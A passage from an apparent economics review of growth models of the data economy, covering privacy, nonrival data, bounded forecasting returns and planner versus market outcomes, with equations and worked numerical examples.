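In their numerical example, Cong and colleagues set population growth, n, at 2 percent a year, θ at 2.5, ω at 1.5, ξ at 0.5 and φ at 0.85. Output per person then grows by about 3.1 percent a year, while data per person shrink at about the same rate, halving every 22 or 23 years. Because the population is growing, total data shrink by only about 1.1 percent a year. Growth continues because the knowledge from earlier data remains and the number of researchers keeps rising.

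The decline comes from privacy concerns, so data that don't affect privacy should change the result. Xie and Zhang, in *A Generalized Model of Growth in the Data Economy*, add readings from factory equipment and data about nature, such as weather records, which take labour to collect but reveal no personal information. If these data can easily replace consumer data, long-run growth is faster. If they are poor substitutes, the growth rate doesn't change, because research still needs the dwindling consumer data.

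### Whether data raise the growth rate

A rearrangement of the second condition shows what data contribute:

(1−φ) · g = (1−ξ) · n + ξ · (growth of total data)

The first term on the right comes from the growing number of researchers and the second from data. Without the second term, growth would be n(1−ξ)/(1−φ). Jones's 1995 model gives the same rate when the exponent on research labour is 1−ξ. He allowed an exponent below one because researchers may duplicate one another's work.

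Cong and colleagues compare this benchmark with their own model when θ approaches 1, so that the benefit of consumption becomes ln c. Richer people then supply neither more nor less data, total data grow at the same rate as the population, and

g = n/(1−φ)

With the other parameters as before, growth is 13.3 percent a year instead of the benchmark's 6.7 percent. Both figures are unrealistic because φ is so close to 1. Growth is faster than in the benchmark because a larger population leaves more records, which now help research as well. The same formula applies to an economy that uses no data and whose research output is proportional to the number of researchers. Data that grow as fast as the population can therefore replace researchers, but they don't produce faster growth than researchers would.

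Data slow growth when θ is 2.5, the value Cong and colleagues use. Total data shrink, so the second term is negative, and growth is 3.1 percent instead of 6.7. Growth is slower the more research relies on this shrinking input, falling from 5.0 to 2.2 percent as ξ rises from 0.25 to 0.75. Cong and colleagues write that growth increases with ξ when θ is above 1, but their formula implies the opposite.

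The sign of the effect depends on φ. With their other parameters, total data grow if φ is below 0.5 and shrink if it is above. They chose 0.85 at their own discretion, but the evidence Jones reviews for the United States as a whole suggests about −2. At −2, the model gives growth of 0.57 percent a year, while data per person shrink at the same rate and total data grow by 1.4 percent. Growth in the benchmark without data is 0.33 percent, so data raise long-run growth in this case.

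The model also leaves out one source of growth. Its exponents on data and researchers add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles research output. But a second laboratory could use the same records as the first, so by the replication argument, doubling the researchers alone should double output. In the example, doing so raises output by only 41 percent. Data therefore act like a rival input within research, unless the low exponent on researchers reflects duplicated work. If that exponent were 1, long-run growth would be 1+ξ times as high, or 4.6 percent in the example.

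### Too few researchers and too much data

The economy has the same long-run growth rate under the market as under a social planner. In both cases people give up less privacy as they get richer, and the knowledge equation is the same. The planner values discoveries more, but by a constant factor, which changes the level of knowledge but not its growth rate.

In the example, the planner puts 20.2 percent of workers into research and the market only 5.6 percent. Part of the gap comes from monopoly pricing. The owner of a new design earns a markup on each unit sold, but relative to wages this profit is only a third of what the design adds to consumption. If inventors received the full amount, the market's research share would rise to about 15 percent. The rest of the gap arises because nobody pays inventors for making later inventions easier.

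Firms have to use more data to keep up the same growth rate with fewer researchers. Cong and colleagues report that the market uses four to five times as much data as the planner would, even though consumers own the data and take their own privacy into account. Jones and Tonetti, by contrast, found that data is used too little.

The multiple seems too high for the parameters in the example. If the two economies had the same stock of knowledge, the market economy would need 3.6 times as much data to make up for having fewer researchers. But its stock of knowledge is much lower in the long run, so it needs fewer inputs to grow at the same rate. Solving the model's equations gives a multiple of about 2.1. People in the market economy sell more data because they are much poorer. If they were as rich as people under the planner, they would sell less data than the planner uses.

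A tax on data is the obvious remedy for overuse, but in the long run it leaves research as understaffed as before. Research firms decide how many people to hire by comparing wages with the value of discoveries, and the tax does not permanently change this comparison. By Cong and colleagues' equations, the economy eventually returns to its old growth rate and division of labour, but data use and consumption stay permanently lower. The economy therefore does not fully return to its original path, contrary to their conclusion.

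A subsidy for research wages directly addresses the shortage of researchers. To reach the planner's research share in the example, the government has to pay about 77 percent of researchers' wages, leaving firms to pay 23 percent. (The formula in the paper's appendix puts the firms' part at half that, apparently because a factor of 1/ξ is missing.) Firms then hire more researchers, knowledge builds up, and people become richer and less willing to sell their data, so the subsidy reduces data use without targeting the price of data.

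The table compares long-run positions in the example. The tax doubles what firms pay for data, and the government returns the revenue to consumers. The government finances the subsidy with a separate tax that does not affect anyone's decisions.

| | Workers in research | Consumption (planner = 100) | Data per person (planner = 100) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 20.2% | 100 | 100 | 3.1% |
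| Market | 5.6% | 15 | 211 | 3.1% |
| Market with data tax | 5.6% | 10 | 189 | 3.1% |
| Market with wage subsidy | 20.2% | 38 | 81 | 3.1% |

The differences in consumption are so large because φ is high, at 0.85. Each discovery makes the next ones much easier, so the effects of a shortage of researchers build up over a very long time. Even with the subsidy, consumption is far below the planner's level, because inventors still charge a markup and consumers therefore buy too few of their products.

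### Using and selling old data

Cong and colleagues also consider a version of their model in which raw data lasts. Research uses a stock of data that grows with each year's supply and loses a fixed fraction of its value every year. They find that this does not change the long-run growth rate, just as lasting data would raise only the level of output in Jones and Tonetti's model.

Their proof assumes that the stock shrinks at the same rate as the yearly supply. This is true only if old data lose value faster than the supply of new data declines. In the example, total supply falls by 1.1 percent a year. Driving logs probably go out of date faster than that, but some medical or genetic records may not. If data never lost value, the stock would level off instead of shrinking, and the growth equation would give 6.7 percent a year instead of 3.1. So reusing raw data can raise the growth rate in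 the special case where data are very durable and the supply is falling.

The other version adds a market for old data. A firm that has bought data from consumers can later resell the data to newcomers, who combine them with new data. Selling raises the firm's risk of being displaced, as in Jones and Tonetti's model, and consumers lose privacy each time someone reuses their data. The growth rate and the division of labour are again unchanged.

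In Cong and colleagues' model, firms sell too much of their old data because they weigh the revenue against their own risk of displacement and ignore the additional loss of privacy. In a numerical example, the planner would sell 53 percent of the data, while firms sell all of it at the displacement risk that Jones and Tonetti assumed. Cong and colleagues had to make that risk twenty times as high before firms sold less than everything, and the share was still 92 percent. Firms sell less than the planner would only when the risk is about seventy times the original. The percentages are illustrative, since the example covers a single resale one period later.

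### When firms own the data

If firms own the data from the start, they no longer have to pay consumers for the loss of privacy. To keep them from simply using everything, Cong and colleagues add a cost of processing data, proportional to d^q with q above 1. Long-run growth is then

g = (ξ + q) · n / [q · (1−φ) − ξ]

and data use per person rises over time instead of falling.

The formula gives strange results in the main example, where growth is positive only if q is above 3.3 and then always exceeds 13 percent a year. Setting φ to −2 gives more plausible figures. If q is 2, firms want their data use to grow faster than consumption, but it can't, because data are a by-product of consumption. Firms therefore use all the available data, and output per person grows by 0.8 percent a year, compared with 0.57 percent when consumers own the data.

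Data ownership affects the growth rate of output here, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's model it affected only the level. This is because ownership now determines whether the share of data that people give up stays constant or keeps falling.

Faster growth is not better for consumers in this case. Li, Wang and Yang note in *Data-Driven Innovation and Growth* (2024) that the planner in this model chooses slower growth than a market in which firms own the data would produce. With θ at 2.5, the well-being people can get from consumption has an upper limit, but the harm from lost privacy does not. If data use rises forever, that harm eventually outweighs all the gains from growth.

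### Economies that generate little data

People cannot supply data they have not generated. Cong and colleagues express this as a limit on growth rates:

growth of d ≤ growth of c + s

The term s stands for digital infrastructure and privacy rules, and it is zero in the basic model. The limit does not matter on the balanced growth path, because data per person fall while consumption rises, but it does matter for an economy that starts with hardly any growth. Such an economy generates little new data, so researchers make few discoveries, and consumption and data continue to grow slowly.

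Cong and colleagues simulated this process with the parameters of the main example. To keep the calculation manageable, they assumed that a planner runs the economy. Data supply per person first grows faster and faster, then peaks and declines. If the economy starts close to zero growth, the limit binds for about 400 years and delays the economy's arrival at its balanced growth path by almost 200 years.

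They call this a growth trap and suggest that international organisations could help by paying for digital infrastructure. In a second simulation, they compare two economies that differ only in their starting points. Raising s to 0.078 for the slower economy, or removing the limit, lets it escape the trap sooner but makes up only part of its delay; such aid helps only while the limit binds.

The word "trap" is somewhat misleading, since the economy does escape and its long-run growth rate is the same as everyone else's. It loses output during the delay and afterwards, a level effect that lasts for many generations. The simulation also assumes that each country has to make all its knowledge from its own data. Jones warns against applying growth models to single countries in this way, and a country with little data can still import products that others developed with theirs.

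### Do stronger privacy concerns raise growth?

Oddly, growth in the model increases with ω, which Cong and colleagues describe as the severity of privacy concerns. If ω rises from 1.5 to 3, long-run growth rises from 3.1 to 5.0 percent. They explain that people who suffer more from the loss of privacy need faster growth as compensation, and compare this with the economist Nancy Stokey's earlier finding about pollution.

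But ω is an exponent, so it measures how steeply the harm rises with the amount of data. A higher ω increases the harm when d is above 1 and reduces it when d is below 1. For example, raising ω from 1.5 to 3 increases the harm from 2.8 to 8 if d is 2, but reduces it from 0.35 to 0.13 if d is one half. In the long run d falls towards zero, so people with a higher ω eventually mind the use of their data less than people with a lower ω.

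This also explains the faster growth. As people get richer, the money they receive is worth less to them, and they want the harm to fall in line with that value. When ω is high, a small cut in data is enough. Data per person shrink by 2.5 percent a year when ω is 3, compared with 3.1 percent when it is 1.5, so researchers have more data to work with.

A weight κ on the harm, as in the other models, is a better measure of how much people care about privacy. Putting κ · d^ω into the condition for selling data changes the amount people supply but not how fast it falls, so κ drops out of the growth formula. It enters the equations the same way as a data tax. In the example, doubling κ permanently lowers output by about 30 percent and data per person by about 10 percent, but does not change the growth rate.

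In Li and colleagues' model, greater concern for privacy makes consumers sell less data, so firms face less risk of displacement and invest more in research. But consumers also earn less from data and buy less, which reduces the reward for research. Greater concern for privacy can therefore raise or lower growth.

Privacy laws can affect long-run growth in Cong and colleagues' model, but only if they keep getting stricter. A fixed cap on data per person eventually has no effect, because people choose to supply less than it allows. A law that forced data per person to shrink by 3.5 percent a year instead of 3.1 would cut growth in the example from 3.1 to 1.7 percent. At 4 percent a year, the loss of data would cancel out the growing number of researchers, and growth would stop. Effects this large again depend on a φ of 0.85.

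### Growth when the population stops growing

The population growth rate, n, multiplies the whole growth formula, so long-run growth is zero if the population is constant. The market then employs no researchers on the long-run path. In their follow-up, Cong and colleagues call this property of semi-endogenous models counterfactual.

The formula describes only the very long run, so growth in economies with little or no population growth is weak evidence against it. Jones estimates that population growth accounts for only about 20 percent of US growth since 1950. Level effects such as rising education account for most of the rest, and they can keep an economy growing for decades after its population stops growing.

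The model also implies a gradual slowdown. If population growth in the example drops from 2 percent to zero and the share of people in research stays the same, growth of output per person takes about 50 years to fall from 3.1 to 1.5 percent. A century after the change, people are more than five times as rich as they were at the start. The slowdown would be faster if firms cut research as its rewards declined, as they do in the model.

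Growth can continue at a constant rate without a growing population only if φ is 1. Cong and colleagues changed φ to 1, Romer's original assumption, in their follow-up.

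## Data used for prediction, and why its returns are bounded (2019–2026)

In both models so far, more data always lead to more output or more discoveries, without limit. In *A Growth Model of the Data Economy*, Farboodi and Veldkamp (2019) instead assume that firms use data to reduce uncertainty, which limits the gains because a forecast can't get better than perfect. They asked whether an economy can keep growing just by accumulating data, as Solow had asked about capital. In the newest version, *A Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2026), they conclude that it can't, unless data also help to create new technology.

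### From sales to better forecasts

A carmaker has to decide how many blue cars to build before it knows how many people will want one. The model covers any decision of this kind, including deliveries and staffing. In each period one choice would turn out best, and the closer a firm comes to it, the higher the quality Q of its goods. Quality has a broad meaning here, so a car in an unpopular colour counts as a worse car. With capital K, the firm's output is

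Y = Q · K^a

A firm's best choice depends on a target that drifts over time, such as the popularity of blue, and on a new random shock in every period. Firms can learn about the target from data, but no amount of data would reveal the shock in advance, so a firm does best by acting on its forecast of the target.

Each unit of goods sold, counted without adjusting for quality, generates z data records, and each record is a noisy signal of the next period's target. More output therefore generates more data, which in turn raise output. Jones and Tonetti's model has a similar feedback, but here it works through better forecasts.

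### How forecast error falls

Farboodi and Veldkamp measure a firm's stock of knowledge, Ω, as 1 divided by the average squared error of its forecast of the target. If that error is 0.5, Ω is 2. By Bayes' law, the rule for updating beliefs with new evidence, each record adds 1/e to Ω, where e is the variance of the noise in the record. Ω rises in proportion to the number of records, but the error, 1/Ω, falls by less with each one.

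A small example uses parameter values from an earlier version, *A Growth Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2021). A firm without data has a squared error of 0.5 in forecasting the target. The noise in each record has a variance of 0.1, so each record adds 10 to Ω. The random shock adds 0.05 to the squared error whatever the firm knows. Quality is 1 minus the total squared error.

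| Records | Squared error in forecasting the target | Total squared error | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.450 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.133 | 0.867 |
| 2 | 0.045 | 0.095 | 0.905 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.060 | 0.940 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.051 | 0.949 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.050 | 0.950 |

The first record raises quality by 0.417, and the next 99 together raise it by 0.082. Even with unlimited data, quality would not exceed 0.95, because the random shock remains. Real forecasts seem to improve in a similar way. Jones and Tonetti report that in Bajari and colleagues' study of Amazon, sales forecasts for a product improved with the square root of the number of weeks of data, so halving the error took about four times as many weeks.

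### How old data lose relevance

Last year's records describe last year's tastes. From one period to the next, the target keeps a fraction b of its distance from its long-run average and then moves by a random amount with variance v. A squared error of 1/Ω in this period's forecast therefore becomes b²/Ω + v in the next. Turning this back into precision and adding m new records gives the law of motion for the stock of knowledge:

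Ω(next period) = 1/(b²/Ω + v) + m/e

The first term is what remains of the old knowledge, and it can never exceed 1/v. Suppose b is 1 and v is 0.5 in the example. A firm that knew this year's target exactly would still start next year with a squared error of 0.5. A firm with one record this year would start with 0.583, so even a thousand times as many records would hardly have helped it a year later. Data are temporally nonrival in this model, but the target's drift limits what old records can contribute.

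The share of knowledge that a firm loses in each period is

1 − 1/(b² + v · Ω)

This share rises with Ω, so firms that know more lose a larger part of it. Farboodi and Veldkamp estimate b at 0.98 and v at 0.0026 from US productivity figures. At those values, a firm with a squared error of 0.01 loses about 18 percent of its knowledge in a year, and a firm with a squared error of 0.0025 loses half. Accountants, by contrast, write off purchased data at a constant rate. (The two economists put the write-off period at three years in one place and fifteen in another.)

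A new firm in a market of established ones can grow slowly at first, because it makes poor products, sells few of them and so collects little data. Its growth then speeds up as higher sales produce more data, which raises sales further, and slows down again as its forecasts approach their maximum accuracy. This S-shaped path appears only for some parameter values. When all firms start with little data, growth is faster early on, because good products are scarce and sell at high prices. In either case, growth stops once new records only replace the knowledge that drift has made obsolete.

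### When data alone cannot sustain growth

Farboodi and Veldkamp define sustained growth as growth that eventually stays above some fixed positive rate. With technology held constant, better forecasts can produce it only if two conditions both hold:

- Output would become infinite as forecasts approached perfection.
- Nothing that affects output is truly random, so enough of today's data would reveal the next period's best choice exactly.

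If perfect forecasts have a finite value, quality has a ceiling. Firms then want only a finite amount of capital, because each additional machine adds less than the last, so total output has a ceiling too. The economy therefore cannot grow by at least 1 percent a year forever, since output would eventually pass that ceiling. If the second condition fails, forecasts never become perfect, so the economy never reaches the infinite output that perfect forecasts would bring.

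A different formula for quality shows how the two conditions work together. Suppose quality were 1 divided by the total squared error. If there were no random shock, 100 records would give a quality of 1,002 and 1,000 records a quality of 10,002, and data could raise output without limit. With the random shock of the example, quality could never exceed 20. (Strictly, the second condition also requires that quality not rise so steeply near a perfect forecast that a few lucky firms make average output infinite.)

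Both conditions seem implausible. A society that knew tomorrow's conditions could at best produce today what it would otherwise have produced tomorrow, which is a finite amount. In an interview for Columbia Business School's *How Will the Data Economy Grow?* (2020), Veldkamp said that "perfect forecasts have a finite value", and that data are in this respect more like capital than ideas. The argument is persuasive for forecasts that improve existing processes, but it does not cover better forecasting methods, which count as new technology.

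Farboodi and Veldkamp estimate that unlimited data would have raised US GDP by almost 30 percent in 2003, but by only 12 percent in 2018. If better forecasts had added 1 percent a year to output from 2018, they would have reached that 12 percent limit in about eleven years. The exact figures depend on a quality formula that has a ceiling, so they illustrate the limit but are not independent evidence for it.

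The ceiling also remains when firms use data to decide what to make. In an extension of the model, firms choose a mix of product attributes and learn most about those they emphasise. The product's quality is a weighted average of its attributes' qualities, each of which has a ceiling.

The 2021 version built the ceiling into its main model by defining quality as a fixed maximum minus the squared error. It derived the two conditions separately, for a more abstract economy. The 2026 version allows any formula in which quality falls as the error grows, so the limit no longer depends on the 2021 formula. It also simplifies the law of motion by counting what a firm learns from its own results as part of its records. The new version drops "growth" from the title and adds an estimate of how much economic value GDP statistics miss.

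### What sharing can still achieve

Jones and Tonetti discuss this objection in their 2019 working paper. They suspect that the productivity gains from sharing data, which they call "level effects", would remain if returns were bounded. They explain that they chose a formula without a bound because it is easier to work with.

They are right that a gain would remain. A carmaker that can't get close to the ceiling with its own data still benefits from other firms' records, which those firms keep after sharing them. But the size of the gain depends on how much the carmaker could learn alone. In the example, a firm with one record reaches a quality of 0.867, so unlimited data from other firms would raise it by only about 10 percent. If records were a hundred times noisier, one record would give a quality of 0.474, and unlimited data would double it.

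The finding that a ban on data sales could halve consumption relies on Jones and Tonetti's formula, which puts no limit on the gains from data. With a limit, the loss could be just as large if the data are noisy, but it could also be far smaller. The estimate therefore can't be applied to data used for prediction without evidence on how close firms already are to the limit.

If the benefit of data has a ceiling, sharing data no longer raises long-run growth. The additional data from a growing number of firms eventually stop adding any benefit, and only the gain from variety remains. In Jones and Tonetti's example, growth with sharing then falls from 0.79 to 0.67 percent a year, the same rate as under a ban on sharing.

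Nonrivalry lets many firms use the same record, while bounded returns limit how much each firm gains from it. The two properties conflict only over whether an ever larger pool of shared data can raise output without limit, and bounded returns mean that it cannot.

### What a firm loses by selling data

If firms lost none of the data they sold, every firm in a competitive market would sell all its data to all the others. To avoid this unrealistic result, Farboodi and Veldkamp assume that a seller loses a fraction ι of the data it sells. Data are fully nonrival when ι is 0 and fully rival when ι is 1. They call data "semi-rival" in their slides for *A Model of the Data Economy*.

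The loss occurs with each sale. Suppose a carmaker has 100 records and ι is 0.1. If it sells every record to five buyers, it makes 500 sales and keeps the equivalent of 50 records. If it sells every record to ten buyers, it has nothing left. The 2021 version did not let a firm sell more records than it had produced, but the newest version lets it sell copies of the same record to several buyers.

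A seller still has a record after selling it, so the loss could represent weaker market power, privacy rules that keep several organisations from using the same data, or the cost of making a deal. These are costs of sharing a nonrival good, much like the risk of displacement in Jones and Tonetti's model. They don't make data rival in Romer's sense, which depends only on technology.

Unlike Jones and Tonetti's model, this model allows a competitive price for data, because the seller loses some knowledge with each copy sold and eventually stops selling.

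Farboodi and Veldkamp find that the market produces and sells the right amount of data in the long run, unless using data harms others. If firms use data to take customers from each other, they produce too much of it and invest too much in capital. But the efficiency result depends on what ι represents, because the social planner in the model bears this loss just as a seller does. That makes sense if ι is a transaction cost. If ι is a loss of market power, it hurts only the seller, and buyers may gain from it. A planner who ignored that private loss would share more data than the market does, as in Jones and Tonetti's model.

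### Data sellers with worse products

A firm that is good at collecting data could keep them and make excellent products, or sell them and make mediocre ones. Farboodi and Veldkamp's 2022 version of *A Model of the Data Economy* shows that if data are nonrival enough, such firms choose to sell, and specialise so much in selling that they end up with less knowledge than their customers.

A firm that sells data loses only part of what the buyer receives. If that share, ι, is one quarter, a firm that sells records for $1 each earns $4 for each whole record it loses. It therefore keeps selling until one more record would be worth four times as much to it as to the buyers.

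A record is worth more to a firm that produces more, because a better forecast improves every unit, and less to a firm that already knows a lot. The equations in the 2024 version of Farboodi and Veldkamp's *A Model of the Data Economy* imply that the seller ends up with less knowledge than the buyer if ι times the number of units the seller makes is smaller than the number the buyer makes. For example, if the seller makes twice as many units as the buyer, it ends up with roughly 30 percent less knowledge when ι is one quarter and roughly 40 percent more when ι is 1.

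Such firms resemble data platforms, which serve huge numbers of people cheaply and earn most of their profit from data. The 2022 version gives Facebook as an example. Facebook uses much of its data itself to sell advertising, but the two economists count this as selling a data service.

The result requires a sizeable share of firms to be good at collecting data. A single such firm could not supply the whole market, and it would keep more knowledge than its competitors and make better products. The proof also assumes that returns to capital diminish quickly and that prices fall only a little as output rises. The main text of the 2026 version no longer includes this analysis, but the model still includes the loss from selling data.

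### Free services in exchange for data

Because each sale produces data as well as revenue, a firm may be willing to give its product away. Suppose an app costs $2 a year to run for each user, and each user's records are worth $1 to each advertiser. If the developer can sell the records to only one advertiser, it has to charge for the app. If it can sell copies to three advertisers, it earns $3 per user and can give the app away. Nonrivalry makes free services more likely because several buyers can share the cost of serving the same user.

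Farboodi and Veldkamp use the term "data barter" for exchanging a service for data without any money. A price of zero is a special case in their model, but the same reasoning applies to every purchase that leaves a useful record. The firm accepts a slightly lower price in return for the customer's data, and GDP statistics include only the money paid.

Data also give new firms a reason to sell at a loss. If a firm's forecasts are so poor at first that its product has negative value, it must lose money before it can become profitable, either by producing at a loss or by buying data. The 2022 version compares this to Amazon, which lost $2.8 billion in its first 17 quarters as a public company. But Amazon was also building warehouses and attracting customers, so the comparison does not show how much of the loss was an investment in data.

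Jones and Tonetti, in *consumers should own their data*, argue that people get Gmail and Tesla cars partly by granting exclusive rights to their data. When those rights are exclusive, others can't use the data, and the gains from sharing it are lost.

### Data used in research

The limit on growth disappears if firms use data to improve technology instead of adjusting existing processes. In the research version of the model, each period's quality starts from the level already reached, and a better forecast makes the next improvement larger:

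Q(this period) = Q(last period) + improvement

The ceiling now applies to each improvement rather than to the level of quality. Data can also determine whether research is worthwhile. Suppose the expected improvement is 0.3 minus the total squared error in the table. Without data it is −0.25, so the firm does no research, but a single record raises it to 0.167, which makes research worthwhile.

This version does not yet meet the definition of sustained growth, however. If quality rises by at most 0.25 each period, its growth rate is at most 2.5 percent when quality is 10 and 0.25 percent when it is 100. Farboodi and Veldkamp note that growth could continue at a constant rate if each improvement were proportional to existing quality. The ceiling would then apply to the growth rate. For example, if random shocks limited improvements to 2 percent a year, better data might raise growth from 1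 to 1.9 percent, but never above 2.

The 2021 version also suggested a research equation that multiplies the contributions of researchers, capital and data. Data's contribution has no upper limit in that equation, as in Cong and colleagues' model, and no research is possible without data. But the two economists doubted that sales records, which may help with marketing, are the right kind of data for research. Real innovations may need data that researchers produce in a laboratory. Growth would then depend on the people and equipment that produce those data, and the equation would not need a separate term for data.

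In the knowledge equation, φ is 0 when improvements are a fixed size and 1 when they are proportional to existing knowledge. If φ is 1, forecasts can contribute to growth permanently even though their accuracy is limited. Sustaining growth with a φ below 1 requires ever more research effort, and better forecasts can add to that effort only until their accuracy reaches its limit.

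## The same data used in production and research at once (2021–2022)

Jones and Tonetti put data into production only, Cong and colleagues at first put them into research only, and Farboodi and Veldkamp treated the two uses in separate versions of their model. In a 2022 follow-up in the *Journal of Economic Dynamics and Control*, Cong and colleagues put both uses into one economy, so that a carmaker and a research laboratory could use the same driving logs. They also held the population constant and set φ to 1, so that long-run growth could not come from population growth.

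### Two equations that share one input

Each of L people supplies an amount d of data, and an intermediary pools the records into a set of size d · L. Every firm buys the whole set and produces Y_i = L_i · (d · L)^η. Adding up N firms of equal size with the variety formula from Jones and Tonetti's model gives

Y = N^(1/(σ−1)) · l_E · d^η · L^(1+η)

where l_E is the share of workers in production. The exponent on L is 1+η because each additional person brings one more pair of hands and one more set of records, and every firm can use the records.

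The remaining workers, a share l_R = 1 − l_E, do research:

dN/dt = ε · N · l_R^(1−ξ) · L · d^ξ

The planner must divide labour between the two sectors, but the same d appears in both equations, which is how the model represents vertical nonrivalry. Well-being is again ln c − κ · d²/2, so the loss of privacy reduces it only once, however many sectors use people's records.

### How much data a planner would share

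If d and the division of labour are constant and the number of varieties grows at rate g_N, output grows at g_N/(σ−1), which is a third of g_N when σ is 4.

If a planner raises everyone's data supply by 1 percent for one year, existing firms produce η percent more during that year, and researchers create ξ percent more new varieties, which remain afterward. When φ is 1, a stock of knowledge that is 1 percent larger today remains 1 percent larger forever, which raises consumption by 1/(σ−1) percent in every later year. At a discount rate of ρ, this permanent gain is worth as much as raising consumption by 1/((σ−1) · ρ) percent for a single year, or about 11 percent when σ is 4 and ρ is 3 percent.

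The planner goes on sharing until the privacy cost of a little more data equals the gains from both uses:

κ · d² = η + G, where G = ξ · g_N / ((σ−1) · ρ)

G is the research gain. It also equals ξ times the growth rate of output, divided by ρ.

The same reasoning applies to workers. Moving people into research pays until

l_R / l_E = (1−ξ) · g_N / ((σ−1) · ρ)

Two equations then fix data and growth together. Solving the data rule for g_N gives the growth rate at which sharing an amount d is worth the loss of privacy:

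g_N = (σ−1) · ρ · (κ · d² − η) / ξ

The research equation gives the growth rate that the economy can achieve with that amount:

g_N = ε · L · l_R^(1−ξ) · d^ξ, where l_R / l_E = (1−ξ) · (κ · d² − η) / ξ

If d is slightly above √(η/κ), achievable growth is higher than required growth, so the planner shares more. Required growth rises with the square of d and eventually overtakes achievable growth, which rises more slowly. The two curves cross once, at the long-run values of d and g_N.

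Data per person therefore settle at a constant amount. Privacy limits what data can contribute in this model, whereas the accuracy of forecasts does so in Farboodi and Veldkamp's. This privacy limit depends on measuring the harm to privacy by the amount of data a person supplies. Cong and colleagues point out that Jones and Tonetti measured it by the proportion of data shared, so the total could keep growing without doing more harm.

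In a poor economy, people may generate less data than the planner wants to share. The planner then shares all of it, and data rise along with consumption. During this phase, data used in production also add to growth. If data rise in proportion to consumption and the division of labour stays the same, output grows 1/(1−η) times as fast as it would from variety growth alone, or 11 percent faster when η is 0.1. This extra growth ends once people generate more data than the planner wants to share.

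### One use at a time

To find out what each use contributes, Cong and colleagues switch them off in turn. If data serve only production, they set ξ to zero. The research gain disappears from the planner's rule, which leaves

d = √(η/κ) and g_N = ε · L − (σ−1) · ρ

The growth rate does not depend on η or κ. Halving the weight on privacy would raise data supply by 41 percent and output by about 3.5 percent, but would not change the growth rate. Data used only in production affect the level of output but not its growth rate.

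If data are used only in research, η is zero and the planner's rule becomes κ · d² = G. Data then affect the growth rate directly, and so does anything that changes the supply of data, such as the weight on privacy.

The numerical example sets η at 0.1, ξ at 0.5, κ at 0.2, σ at 4, ρ at 3 percent, and both L and ε at 1. It compares planned economies and so leaves out market distortions.

| Use of data | Variety growth per year | Data per person | Workers in research |
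|---|---|---|---|
| Production and research | 2.916 | 9.03 | 94.2% |
| Research only | 2.910 | 8.99 | 94.2% |
| Production only | 0.910 | 0.71 | 91.0% |

The figures in the top row satisfy the planner's rule. η is 0.1 and G is 0.5 × 2.916/0.09, or 16.2, so they add up to 16.3, which matches κ · d² at 0.2 × 9.03².

These growth rates are not realistic. A value of 2.916 means that varieties grow by 292 percent a year and output by 97 percent, with 94 percent of the workforce in research. The loss of privacy hurts people as much as dividing everyone's consumption by about 3,500 would. Cong and colleagues say the literature does not determine η, κ or ξ, and they use the numbers to illustrate the theory.

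Adding the production use to the research use raises variety growth from 2.910 to 2.916. The logs are now useful to carmakers too, so the planner has another reason to share them, and researchers also get the additional records. η therefore affects growth when research can use the same data, although it has no effect when production is the only use. Unexpectedly, the planner also puts a larger share of people into research when data become more useful in production, because each researcher has more data to work with.

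The gap between 0.910 and 2.916 is harder to interpret. Setting ξ to zero removes data from research, but it also raises the exponent on researchers from one half to one, so the two economies have different research technologies. If ξ had stayed at one half, research without data would have produced nothing. The size of the gap also depends on the unit used to measure data. With units ten times as large, κ would be 20 instead of 0.2, and unless ε changed too, variety growth with both uses would be 0.55, less than with production alone. The comparison between research only and both uses is sounder because the research equation is the same in both.

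The finding that production data leave growth unchanged depends on the form of the production function. In an appendix, Cong and colleagues use one that has constant returns to labour and data together, Y_i = L_i^(1−η) · (d · L)^η. Output is then proportional to N^(1/(σ−1)+η) instead of N^(1/(σ−1)). Splitting the workforce among more firms now raises output, since each firm has fewer workers but still uses the full data set. Their equations imply that η then affects long-run growth even if data serve only production, while κ and the amount of data people supply still do not. The growth effect comes from sharing data among a growing number of firms, which is horizontal nonrivalry.

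### Why research matters more

Cong and colleagues say research dominates in their model partly because knowledge accumulates, whereas data used in production help only in the year they are used.

Under the planner's rule, the research gain in the example is 162 times the production gain, mostly because of the example's impossible growth rate. If output grew by 2 percent a year, G would be 0.5 × 0.02/0.03, or one third, compared with an η of 0.1, and research would still account for about three quarters of the reason to share data. At that growth rate, research accounts for more than half whenever ξ is above 0.15. Nobody has a firm estimate of ξ, so the claim that research dominates is plausible but not established.

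The other reason is what Cong and colleagues call "desensitizing." The blueprints, program code and general patterns that research makes from raw records cause no further loss of privacy, whereas tuning the current cars takes fresh logs, and causes a new loss of privacy, every year. The economy can therefore keep growing with a constant flow of personal data, because the growing stock of knowledge contains none. This holds only if nobody can recover the original records from the research results. A statistical model that reproduced individual patients' histories would count as knowledge in the equations but would not be desensitized.

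The model makes another optimistic assumption about privacy. If a carmaker and a laboratory both hold a driver's logs, the logs could leak from two places, but the assumed harm to the driver is the same as if only one held them. Cong and colleagues test this assumption by multiplying the harm by 1+α when both sectors use the data. Growth is still slightly faster than with research use alone when α is 0.006, but it is slower when α is 0.008, and the planner would then do better to limit the use of data in production.

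The second use slows growth once the increase in privacy costs it causes, α, exceeds η/G, where G is the research gain when research is the only use. In the example, G is 16, so the threshold is below 1 percent, which makes the benefit of the second use seem fragile. If ε is reset so that output grows by 2 percent a year when both uses come without extra privacy costs, the threshold rises to about 36 percent, and the second use can do considerable additional harm before it slows growth.

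### If each record could serve only one sector

Switching off one use of data removes the benefits of that use as well as the sharing, so it does not isolate the effect of vertical nonrivalry. A better test keeps both uses but makes data rival between them, so that a record used by a carmaker is not available to the laboratory. Cong and colleagues do not report this case, so the calculation below is a new one based on their equations. Data remain nonrival within each sector, so all carmakers still share the data allocated to production.

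Let d_E be the data per person that go to production and d_R the data that go to research, with d = d_E + d_R. The privacy cost depends on the total. The planner gives each sector records until its gain from one more equals the privacy cost:

κ · d · d_E = η

κ · d · d_R = G

Adding the two lines gives κ · d² = η + G, which is the rule for nonrival data. The rule for the total is therefore unchanged, but research now receives only a fraction G/(η + G) of it. The labour rule is also unchanged, and with ξ at one half it becomes l_R/l_E = G. The last condition is the research equation with d_R in place of d:

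g_N = ε · √(l_R · d_R)

With the parameters of the example, the solution is a g_N of about 2.904. To check it:

- G = 0.5 × 2.904/0.09 = 16.13
- d = √(16.23/0.2) = 9.01
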